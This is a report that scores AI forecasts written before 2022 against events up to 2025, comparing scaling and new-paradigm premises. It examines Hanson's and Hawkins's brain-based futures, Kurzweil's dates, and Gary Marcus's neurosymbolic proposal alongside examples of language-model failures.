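# Scaling or new breakthroughs: how the technical premises of AI scenarios written before 2022 fared

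## What the two premises claim and how a forecast can be scored on them

Forecasts and stories about advanced artificial intelligence written before 2022 differ in how they assume engineers will build it. Some use the scaling premise, which is that the machine-learning methods of the day would lead to advanced AI with more computing power, more data and bigger models. Others use the new-paradigm premise, which is that those methods would not be enough and advanced AI would need something new, such as a hybrid of learned networks and explicit symbols, or a method taken from the brain.

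Clear statements of both premises appeared in 2020. In February, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded from GPT-2, OpenAI's text-writing program, that "a more fundamental rethink is required" (*The Next Decade in AI*, 2020). In May, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The essayist Gwern Branwen drew the opposite conclusion from it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), arguing that once researchers have a suitable design, "we can simply train ever larger NNs" (neural networks) and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge.

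Branwen's view had support from an older argument, Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit cheaper computing had repeatedly won, usually against methods into which people had built their own knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples were closed tasks, such as board games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. GPT-3 moved some people toward the scaling view. According to the workshop report *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), participants found it remarkable that new abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to hold for much larger models.

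### The technical terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It passes an input, such as a photo or a sentence turned into numbers, through layers of simple units that multiply and add to produce an output. A training procedure sets the parameters, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. It shows the network an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this perhaps millions of times. "Deep learning" means doing this with many layers.

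Marcus gave the example of a simple network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers, using only numbers that end in 0. It copies other numbers that end in 0 correctly, but given 1111 it typically returns 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every training example. A person works out after a few tries that the rule is to copy the number. Marcus took the failure as a sign that networks of this kind do not learn the rule at all. Branwen's general explanation for such failures was that small networks trained on little or monotonous data learn shortcuts, while large networks trained on varied data cannot rely on them.

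The transformer is a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. It processes text as short pieces called tokens. Each layer updates a token with information from other tokens, using learned weights to set how much each one counts. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. Branwen described how the model learns harder things as training continues. It first learns letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together. Much later it learns things like keeping a character's pronouns consistent, which improves its average prediction by less than 0.02 bits per character, even though any reader would notice a wrong pronoun at once. He bet that a model can remove the last small errors only by something like reasoning.

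Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score instead of a text to imitate. The model tries an action and receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. A game-playing program can learn this way from wins and losses without being shown the right moves, though someone still has to supply the scoring.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Branwen gives a figure of 3,640 petaflop-days for GPT-3. One petaflop-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, so the total is roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

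A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that prediction error fell along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grew, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the error only slightly. If size matters much more than design, at least within one family of designs, then building larger models looks like a sensible research plan.

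Doubling the parameters removes only about 5 percent of the error, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise puts the gain from each doubling of model or data at a few percent. The curves are also local fits to experiments, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes from universal theorems because different experimental conditions can give different slopes. More important for forecasting, a scaling law predicts error but not which skills will appear at a given level of error. Branwen, for example, asked what a further 30 percent drop in error would bring and answered, "I don't know."

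### Strict scaling, broad scaling and the new paradigm

"Scaling" covers two claims that diverged soon after GPT-3 appeared. Strict scaling is the claim that making models larger, with the same architecture and training objective, will keep producing more capable AI. Broad scaling is the claim that deep learning will remain the core method while its architectures, data and training stages improve step by step. The new-paradigm premise is that advanced AI needs a different principle of learning or representation, which contradicts both claims.

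Suppose the first advanced AI turned out to be one of these systems:

| The system | Strict scaling | Broad scaling | New-paradigm premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger GPT-3, still trained only to predict text | right | right | wrong |
| GPT-3 trained further by reinforcement learning | wrong | right | wrong |
| A simulated human brain | wrong | wrong | right |

People argue about the middle row, and something like it happened early, on a modest scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers retrained GPT-3 without changing its architecture. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to requests. The model learned to imitate these answers, on about 13,000 requests in all. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a separate network learned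 to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers used the predicted ranking as the reward for reinforcement learning and called the resulting model InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers in about 85 percent of comparisons.

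For strict scaling this is an embarrassment: a change in training bought more than a hundredfold increase in size had. For broad scaling it is business as usual. (How much weight it bears is another matter. The raters judged helpfulness on requests of the kind OpenAI's customers sent, which is only one sort of ability, and the researchers saw performance slip on some standard language tests until they adjusted the recipe. The small model had also been through pretraining first, like its larger relative.)

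OpenAI's own team did not commit to the strict version of the scaling premise. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, warned that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and named reinforcement learning and the addition of images among the promising next steps. Branwen called GPT an old approach with known flaws and expected better designs. Refuting strict scaling therefore does little to refute either position.

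Broad scaling has the opposite weakness, because it can be defined so loosely that any success counts in its favour. Marcus's paper helps to set a limit. He saw value in larger data sets for GPT-2 and improvements to its architecture, but held that they would not be enough. He was therefore denying broad scaling as well as the strict kind, so he and its defenders disagree about the same claim. An approach falls outside broad scaling when it changes the principle of learning or representation. A system that has to keep its knowledge in explicit symbols and rules would therefore not count as scaling. Reinforcement learning on GPT-3 would, because it still adjusts the parameters of the same network. Some systems are hard to classify, such as a language model that writes a short program and hands it to an ordinary computer to run.

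Loose wording prolonged the dispute well after 2021. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field in March 2025, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). Of 475 researchers in the accompanying survey, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area. The technology site TechSpot reported the same number as a judgment on adding computing power and data to current models, which is close to strict scaling. The survey's phrase could also cover broad scaling, so a respondent who expected deep learning to reach AGI after several more rounds of improvement could have answered either way.

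### Method and date are separate claims

Forecasts based on scaling were not always earlier than those that called for new ideas. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, based a 2020 forecast on the growth of computing power, which puts her among the scaling writers. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, and gave it a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected her method and expected AI sooner. The closest thing to a numerical forecast from him in that essay is an even-odds bet on 2030, which he did not make entirely in earnest.

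Branwen described another such combination at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to Branwen, DeepMind expected to build AGI piece by piece, modeled on a mammal's brain. The pieces would be large and expensive, and researchers still had to invent them. He guessed in 2020 that this would take "another decade or two", which puts AGI in the 2030s, well before Cotra's median. This is an outsider's account of DeepMind, and AGI and transformative AI are different targets, so the dates are only roughly comparable. Still, it shows that a writer can think new ideas are needed and expect them soon.

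Yudkowsky gave the reason in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about making minds, and how much computing power the job requires given what they know. Only the available computing power follows a steady trend. The amount required is almost wholly unknown, and a good idea can reduce it overnight. This is also why forecasters sometimes combine hardware and better algorithms into a single measure, effective compute. Yudkowsky pointed out that people foresaw heavier-than-air flight and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945.

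A correct or missed date is therefore only weak evidence, by itself, about whether the author had the method right.

### The four checks

Each case is therefore judged on four separate questions, using evidence up to the end of 2025. Evidence from 2026 is included, with its date, only where it changes a verdict.

1. Premise: had events borne out what the author assumed about method?
2. Dates: did the things the author dated happen when the author expected them?
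3. Mechanism: did the cause the author named produce the result?
4. Confidence: did the author sound about as sure as the record justifies?

The premise check cannot treat the two camps equally. A scaling writer predicts that scaling will keep working, so the best possible mark at the end of 2025 is "so far, yes". A new-paradigm writer predicts that existing methods will never reach some goal. That prediction fails if they reach it, but only if the writer said what the goal was. Marcus partly did. He wanted "robust" AI, which applies what it knows across a wide range of problems as reliably as an ordinary adult would, and he called this a more modest aim than AGI. The check scores each author against the target he or she chose.

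Scoring a forecast's dates shouldn't penalize detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published a year-by-year story, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021. He asked anyone who later held its errors against him to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair demand, because anyone who makes fifty dated claims will get some wrong. This report therefore scores dates by the share of dated claims that missed, and gives a text without dates neither credit nor blame on this check.

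The mechanism check carries the most weight, because it decides whether a forecast was right for the right reasons. In this report, that means that what the author predicted happened, and that it happened through the cause the author gave. InstructGPT shows how a forecast could get the outcome right and the cause wrong. A writer in 2020 might have predicted that a language model would follow plain instructions well by 2022 because models would by then be a hundred times larger. The prediction would have come true on time, but the reason would have been wrong, since Ouyang and colleagues got the improvement by retraining, and got it even in a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Anyone who scored only outcomes would credit that writer with being right about scaling. In real cases, several causes usually worked at once, and an author who named one of them may get only partial credit.

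Confidence is the least precise of the four criteria, because one outcome can almost never show that a probability was wrong. The absence of transformative AI at the end of 2025 is almost no evidence against a forecast that gave it a 10 percent chance by 2031. Most of these authors gave no probabilities, so their confidence has to be judged from their wording. Marcus wrote that "we have no hope" of robust AI without what he called deep understanding, while Kokotajlo wrote that he would "fully expect the actual world to diverge quickly" from his story. A miss should therefore count more heavily against Marcus's claim than against Kokotajlo's.

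### Which texts count, and which ones get forgotten

A text qualifies as a case if it was published before 2022, states a premise about method, and makes checkable claims. There are six cases, three from each side. The new-paradigm cases are the brain-based futures of the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Jeff Hawkins (counted as one case), Marcus's proposal for hybrid systems, and a book of stories set in 2041 by the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the novelist Chen Qiufan. The scaling cases are texts by Branwen, Cotra and Kokotajlo.

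These are different kinds of writing. Lee's book and Kokotajlo's text contain stories. Marcus's is a research programme for what people ought to build, and events can mostly test only its claim that nothing else will work. Cotra's is a numerical model, which can have sound inputs and a bad output, or the reverse. Stories need the most care, because an author may include an event to serve the plot without expecting it to happen. Kokotajlo complained that most authors pick an ending and arrange events to reach it. He tried instead to write 2022 first, then 2023 taking 2022 as given, and so on. Where an author has not worked this way, an event in a story counts as a prediction only if the author vouches for it outside the story.

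Only text written before 2022 counts as a forecast, so later additions to web pages must be excluded. The online copy of *The Scaling Hypothesis* now includes a note from October 2025 that answers one of Branwen's 2020 questions with "Roughly, yes". Kokotajlo also added corrections to his text after he posted it.

The worst problem with the sample, and a harder one to fix, is that people remember texts that came true. Branwen's essay still has readers partly because larger models kept getting better, and if they had stalled in 2021 it would probably be forgotten. Somebody may well have written an equally confident essay about another technique that went nowhere, and nobody now looks it up. Taking three texts from each side does not fix this, because texts are forgotten within each side. The bias probably favors the scaling writers more, since Marcus, Lee and Hanson had readers for reasons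 other than a successful forecast. The number of hits among the six texts is therefore not an estimate of how well people predicted AI before 2022. The mechanism check is less affected by the bias, since a text can be remembered for a lucky outcome and still have named the wrong cause.

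## Robin Hanson and Jeff Hawkins: futures that depend on copying or understanding the brain

Some writers before 2022 expected advanced AI to come from copying or understanding the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought engineers would copy individual brains into computers without understanding how they think. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot hand-held computer and later founded the brain-research company Numenta, thought engineers would have to understand the brain first and could then build machines that work on the same principle. Neither expected larger neural networks of the existing kind to produce advanced AI.

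### Hanson's world of copied minds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future run by whole brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of one person's brain, made from a scan and accurate enough to behave as that person did. Ems can be copied like any computer file, so an employer who needs a thousand programmers can train one good em and copy it a thousand times. Wages then fall to roughly the cost of the hardware, and the economy doubles every few weeks. Most ems work nearly all the time in a few hot, crowded cities of computers, where cooling pipes take up about half the space.

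Nearly all of this depends on the assumption that emulations exist and are cheap. Hanson uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out the consequences, and nothing that happened up to 2025 bears on them. Events can test only his account of how emulation would arrive and his view that it would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI.

Hanson explained the method to the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, by comparing it to rescuing an old program from an old computer. A programmer could study the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. Or the programmer could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program on it without reading a line. Doing this for a brain takes three technologies:

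- scans that show, in fine spatial and chemical detail, which cells connect to which
- a model of each type of brain cell, covering how it takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out
- cheap, fast computers that can run all those cell models in parallel

Hanson thought that none of the three technologies was good enough yet, but that all of them probably would be "within roughly a century". He thought that if computers were ready last, everyone would see the change coming and many groups would be prepared. If the cell models were ready last, somebody might finish them when scans and computers were already available, and ems could arrive with little warning.

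### Why he expected ems to come first

Hanson's main reason was that starting over is hard. Systems such as cities, languages and legal codes have accumulated a huge amount of detail that fits the things around them, so people adapt the old system instead of designing a new one from nothing. He thought the human mind was an extreme case, since the whole economy has adapted to its quirks. A new kind of mind that inherits all this detail at once should therefore beat one that engineers have to build piece by piece.

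Hanson bet on this at even odds against Joshua Fox. The bet will be settled when human-level machine minds control more computing power than people do. If those machines are closer to an emulation of a particular brain than to the general algorithms in AI journals, Hanson wins whatever $3,000 invested in a stock-market fund has grown to by then.

Hanson also thought that ordinary AI research was very slow. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), when Hanson met experienced AI researchers, he asked how far their own subfield had come toward human ability in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way. At 5 percent every twenty years, the whole distance would take 400 years, the figure Alexander reports, and at 10 percent it would take 200. Hanson concluded that AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. Bayesian Investor's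 *AGI Timelines* (2016) identified this as one of the most important assumptions in Hanson's book. It matters because employers would not need ems if other AI could already do the work.

Hanson still held this view in September 2019, when he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. He said that each AI boom since the 1960s had rested on demonstrations that amazed people at the time, and that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was impressive in about the same way. Because most innovation consists of many small steps, he thought a field that had needed seventy years to get partway was unlikely to cover the rest in five.

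Alexander found these arguments weak. Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, and relied on informal conversations instead. For brain emulation, he cited a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists. Alexander also pointed out that engineers had built cars without imitating muscles and airplanes without flapping wings. Hanson compared minds to things people inherit and adapt, like legal codes, so the two men disagreed about whether a mind is more like those or like a machine that engineers can design from scratch.

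Hanson was less sure of the scenario than its detail suggests. He expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and for at least 10 percent overall. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, these figures imply about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold, though this is very rough because both figures are minimums. He told Horgan only that the scenario had at least a 1 percent chance, which was his bar for a scenario that deserves a book. Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, cites Hanson's odds of less than one in a thousand that the forecast is right in every respect. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias answering the review, Hanson claimed less expertise on whether ems would come than on what would happen if they did.

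### Hawkins's theory of the neocortex

Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) is about the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the human brain. The neocortex contains about 150,000 columns, small stacks of cells standing side by side. Hawkins claims that every column learns its own models of the world, so the brain holds thousands of models of a familiar object at once.

A column stores such a model in a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. When a finger slides over a coffee cup, a column tracks where the finger is on the cup and predicts what it will touch next, such as the rim or the handle. If the prediction is wrong, the column corrects its model. Many columns do this at once for different fingers and for the eyes, and the brain combines their guesses into a single perception of a cup. Hawkins thought that people handle abstract ideas the same way, with reference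 frames for words and even for mathematics, but he worked out that part in much less detail.

From this Hawkins drew a list of what a generally intelligent machine needs. According to a summary by the blogger Pedersen, it must learn continuously, learn by moving and interacting, have models of objects that it can combine and use for prediction, and store what it knows in reference frames. Hawkins thinks deep learning lacks such models of objects. Nothing in GPT-3's design, for example, gives it a model of a cup with a handle on one side.

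According to a Siemens write-up of an interview with him, Hawkins believed that deep-learning systems would never be intelligent and that a thinking machine needed a new method. He compared himself to the computing pioneers of the 1930s, who could define a computer before anyone had the technology to build one and were confident that somebody would. He felt the same about his own work, but the comparison doesn't include a date for when a thinking machine would be built.

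Limited hardware doesn't explain the wait well, though. A programmer's review, *Thoughts on Hawkins' "A Thousand Brains"* (2024), points out that 150,000 columns is a manageable number for current machine learning, and that a rough estimate of the memory required suggests simulating a few of them is feasible. If the theory is right and complete enough to build from, small versions of it should already work. Pedersen objects that crows, ravens and octopuses are intelligent but have no cortical columns, so columns can't be the only way to produce intelligence. Reference frames could still be necessary, if those animals have them in some other form.

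### Kurzweil's mixture of the two premises

The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on both scaling and understanding the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he based his dates on the falling price of computing, as a scaling writer would. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person in conversation, by 2029, and a "singularity" of runaway technological change in 2045. But he didn't think computing power alone would produce intelligence. He expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, region by region, and predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He therefore dated both the method and the result more precisely than Hanson or Hawkins did.

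### How far brain emulation had come by 2025

The most thorough account is by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They describe how researchers map a brain's wiring: they fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and use AI software to trace each cell from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. A complete map of this kind is called a connectome. These were the largest maps at the end of 2025:

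| Animal | Neurons | What researchers had mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | the whole nervous system, first in 1986 and about ten times since |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | a whole female brain (2024); a whole male brain and nerve cord (2025) |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons (2025), or 0.2 percent of the brain |
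| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimeter of temporal cortex with about 16,000 cells (2024), of which people had fully checked 104 |

Mapping the fly's brain was an achievement. It has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system, and when Hanson published in 2016, the worm was the only one of the four animals with a complete map. The mouse and human samples, however, are tiny parts of their brains, and the human sample is less than a millionth of the whole.

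Costs have fallen too, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost about $8.6 trillion. The report's short companion, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the cost of a human map down to around $100 billion. A mouse brain is a more realistic target, but still expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging one would cost $200 million to $300 million and having people check the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

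Of Hanson's three technologies, scanning has therefore progressed from worms to flies, and computers are further along. A single graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes about 0.1 quadrillion operations per second, which one processor can also supply. But the simulation also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest such processor had less than a third of a terabyte. Other researchers have used large clusters to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain. These show that the hardware can handle that scale, but nobody had data on an actual person's wiring or cell properties to put into them.

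The cell models are the furthest behind. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a signal passes or how the receiving cell responds. Researchers have to record living neurons to learn that, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest recordings covered about 80 percent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half the neurons in the worm, usually at speeds too slow to catch every signal. In mice, the largest covered about a million neurons, or 1 percent.

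Nearly forty years after the first map of the 300 neurons in the worm C. elegans, models of the worm reproduce some of its basic behaviors. In 2016, Alexander called attempts to model it a litany of failures. Fly models have done better, correctly predicting how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming. But when Zanichelli and colleagues rated brain models on ten dimensions, no model scored highly on all of them.

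The revised summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* says that neuroscientists are now collecting enough data to emulate zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. The companion document forecasts such emulations within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, suggests that simulating a human brain is likely a few decades away. One of the institute's scientists worked on the emulation report, so this estimate is not independent. People who work on a technology also tend to be optimistic about it.

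### Which claims survive

Hanson, Hawkins and Kurzweil can be defended on the grounds that they described a route that would work if people followed it, or allowed a very long time for it. This defense is sound, since a slower route may still be possible after another gets ahead, but it helps the three writers to very different degrees.

Progress on the fruit fly brain helps Hanson most. His claim that brain emulation is possible and could arrive within a century, by about 2116, is compatible with that progress and still stands. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so some of the slowness probably reflects how few people are trying. Hanson's social analysis also stands, since it was always conditional on emulation arriving.

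His claim that ems would come first isn't protected in the same way, because it predicts which of two technologies will arrive sooner. At the end of 2025 no machine had met the terms of his bet with Fox, so strictly he hadn't lost. But conventional AI was advancing much faster than he had allowed for. OpenAI announced GPT-3 eight months after the AI Impacts interview, and within a few years machines could "write stories, create art from text descriptions", as the introduction to The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans* puts it. Nobody can say what percentage of the way to human ability this represents, but it is hard to reconcile with progress of 5 to 10 percent every twenty years.

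Hanson was partly right about the work needed to build a new mind. Inheriting detail from old minds can save an enormous amount of that work, as he argued, and he also mentioned new frameworks that could transfer the detail. He expected it to come from scanned cells, but pretraining gets a good deal of it from what people have written.

Zanichelli and colleagues explain that a language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to live on as an em. It may not matter to employers, who only want the work done, and Hanson's economy depends on them.

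His later statements show little change of mind. When The Blaze asked him by what year AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving, he answered that it "probably won't be here until 2150". According to a later recap of his views, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the next great acceleration of economic growth sometime in the next few centuries. He also made another bet that ems would arrive before AGI built from scratch, this time with the researcher Matthew Barnett. In October 2024, 71 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave him a 3 percent chance of winning (Barnett, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*). Hanson was much too confident that AI would be slow, though he was open about his odds on ems.

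The defense helps Hawkins less, because he claimed that his route was necessary. A machine built on columns and reference frames might still be intelligent, and no result from deep learning could rule that out, but Numenta, which he founded in 2005, has not shown that such a machine would be. Siemens describes the company's work on network layers that keep old knowledge while learning new things, and on processors designed for its ideas. Its most direct test of the theory is Monty, a program released as open source in 2024, which learns the shapes of objects by moving a sensor over them. Shortform, a book-summary site, adds that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are designing hardware modeled on cortical columns. All of this is research on the principle, and after twenty years Numenta had nothing as generally useful as an ordinary chatbot.

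Whether Hawkins was right that deep learning will always be non-intelligent depends on what "intelligent" means. If a system is intelligent only when it stores knowledge in reference frames, he is right by definition, whatever deep learning achieves. If intelligence means being able to do a wide range of mental work, his claim became less plausible every year from 2020 to 2025. He did name some requirements that critics of deep learning can fairly raise, such as continuous learning. But he never tied them to a task that deep learning would fail, so the premise check can't score his claim as either a hit or a clear miss. He doesn't seem to have softened his view. In a more recent podcast, announced on a Lenovo community page, he again calls deep learning fancy pattern matching and says that real intelligence will come only after someone figures out how the brain works.

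Kurzweil's predicted date has held up better than his predicted route. The route is still open, but it was behind schedule. By the mid-2020s neuroscientists were still working toward a faithful model of a fly, and nobody had effective software models of human intelligence taken from the brain. His date of 2029 for the Turing test was still in the future at the end of 2025, and it looked much less eccentric than it had in 2005. If a machine passes his test on time, he will have been right about the date and about the importance of cheaper computing, but the software will have come mostly from training networks on data rather than from studying the brain, as he proposed.

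## Gary Marcus: hybrids of neural networks and symbols

Gary Marcus also took the human mind as his guide, but he wanted to give machines its ability to work with rules and symbols, as people do in algebra, rather than copy the brain's cells. In *The Next Decade in AI* (February 2020), he proposed joining that ability to deep learning in a neurosymbolic system, meaning one that combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs.

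The proposal rests on three separate claims. Marcus claimed that more data and bigger networks would leave certain failures in place, that reliable AI would have to be a hybrid, and that the hybrid would need particular parts, above all an internal model of the world that it keeps up to date. Someone could agree that scaling leaves failures behind but prefer another solution, or favor hybrids without thinking they need the parts Marcus proposed.

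### What GPT-2 got wrong

Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginnings of short texts and let it continue them. In one, someone had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2 wrote that the clothes were "at my mom's house". In another, two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. It also wrote that toy soldiers in a broken bottle would "probably follow you in there", and that a raccoon in a skunk costume would be a skunk.

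GPT-2 did answer the laundry question with a place and the frog question with a number. Marcus argued that it had learned which words tend to occur together, but nothing about laundry or frogs. Word patterns often lead to a sensible answer, as when GPT-2 suggested lighting a fire with a match, but it also suggested using a dry cotton ball to cover the fuse. Marcus called this ability "pointillistic" because it works in many cases but fails unpredictably in similar ones.

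More training text didn't seem to fix the problem. While Marcus was editing the paper, Google released Meena, a chatbot trained on 341 gigabytes of text, almost ten times as much as GPT-2. Meena named Avenged Sevenfold as both its favorite and its least favorite band. Marcus compared this with his seven-year-old son, who had read the sentence "The cat is on the mat" over his shoulder. When Marcus asked whether an elephant would fit on the mat, the boy said it depended on the size of the mat. Marcus wrote that expecting that kind of reasoning to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle".

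A few prompts and two chatbots are thin evidence for so strong a conclusion. They show what GPT-2 and Meena did, but not what a model a hundred times larger would do. Marcus had a second argument, from his old experiment with a small network that could copy only even binary numbers. Adding layers or making them bigger didn't help. If a failure comes from a network's design, size won't remove it. In early 2020, nobody knew whether a transformer trained on a large part of the internet had the same flaw.

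### The four steps

Marcus's proposal starts with variables. A program that computes y = x + 2 gives the right answer for every number, including ones it has never been given, because x can stand for any number. A programmer writes that rule down, whereas a neural network has to approximate it from examples. Written rules don't learn, however, while the networks Marcus had studied learned well but generalized poorly to unfamiliar cases. The first of his four steps is a "hybrid architecture" that can both learn from examples and apply rules to unfamiliar cases. He thought it necessary but far from sufficient.

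The next step is large-scale knowledge, much of it about causes and general enough to reuse. Marcus doubted that a machine could simply collect this from the web, because few people write essays about what happens to the contents of broken bottles. He and two colleagues had instead written logical axioms about containers, for example that two objects can't overlap in space and that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. A robot with enough such axioms could, in principle, look at an oddly shaped kettle and infer where the water will come out. GPT-2's answer was the top half of the kettle. Marcus thought machines would have to learn most of their knowledge, but he wanted designers to build in basic frameworks for time, space and causality.

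The third step is reasoning. Marcus's best example was CYC, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat launched in 1984 to write common sense in formal logic, and which took thousands of person-years. CYC could follow the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* and draw intricate conclusions from what each character knew at each moment, but only after people had translated the story into logic by hand. Marcus admitted that most researchers who knew CYC regarded it as a failure. He valued it as proof that a machine could reason this way at all.

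The last step is the cognitive model, a running record of the people and things in a situation. For example, someone who hears that a shelf holds two books and that a friend has added another updates the record to three. A machine that kept such a record could report where the dry cleaning was. CYC's staff had written its records by hand, and Marcus wanted machines to build them from text or video. He said hardly anyone was working on that, but he made it the center of the paper. Without structured internal models of the world, he wrote, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2," right about some things but never dependable.

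### Which failures survived

Marcus's choice of examples is a rough measure of how far the models came, because critics don't usually move to harder examples while the easy ones still work. In 2020 he could make a leading model fail with a prompt about six frogs. By July 2024 he was using altered riddles, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus 2024). In the original riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a doctor refuses to operate on the surviving boy "because he's my son"; the doctor is the boy's mother. Colin Fraser, a statistician who collects such failures, gave ChatGPT a version in which the mother is dead, and ChatGPT still answered that the doctor was the mother. A year later Marcus was using crossword grids and long puzzles.

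Like the laundry question, the riddle tests whether a model can keep track of a stated fact when familiar wording suggests a different answer. Marcus said in 2024 that some systems got some of these variations right, but that he could always find one that a given system would get wrong.

By the middle of 2025, the successes were much harder to dismiss. According to Scientific American, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, correctly answered 25.4 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Nearly 1,000 experts had written the exam's 2,500 questions, which covered more than a hundred disciplines. A model that can do that presumably doesn't make the mistake of counting seventeen frogs on a log. But it may still fail on something easy, which was Marcus's point about pointillistic ability, and a high score on a hard exam can't rule that out.

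The other main type of failure Marcus describes is a rule that breaks down outside the range of the training examples. In his 2020 paper he mentions a mathematics program that could add up a string of ones correctly only if there were six or fewer. In 2024 he reported that language models multiplied four-digit numbers much better than six-digit ones. In 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another, one ring at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger ring on a smaller one. With n rings, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three rings take 7 moves and eight take 255.

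In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) recounts that the models handled small stacks but broke down on larger ones, for instance at eight rings. The models still had a limit, though it had moved a long way from the seventh 1. It is less clear how much this proves about understanding, since a person who knows the method perfectly well could also lose their place somewhere in 255 moves.

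The Apple researchers had not let the models write code, and another group got much better results by letting OpenAI's model o3 do so. The engineer Brooker (2025) thinks a test that allows this is more important. He asked a coding assistant, Kiro, to build a Tower of Hanoi game, and said that systems combining language models with tools had been able to play it for several generations. He is right if the aim is to get the puzzle solved, but a network doing better by handing the job to a program supports Marcus's claim about networks.

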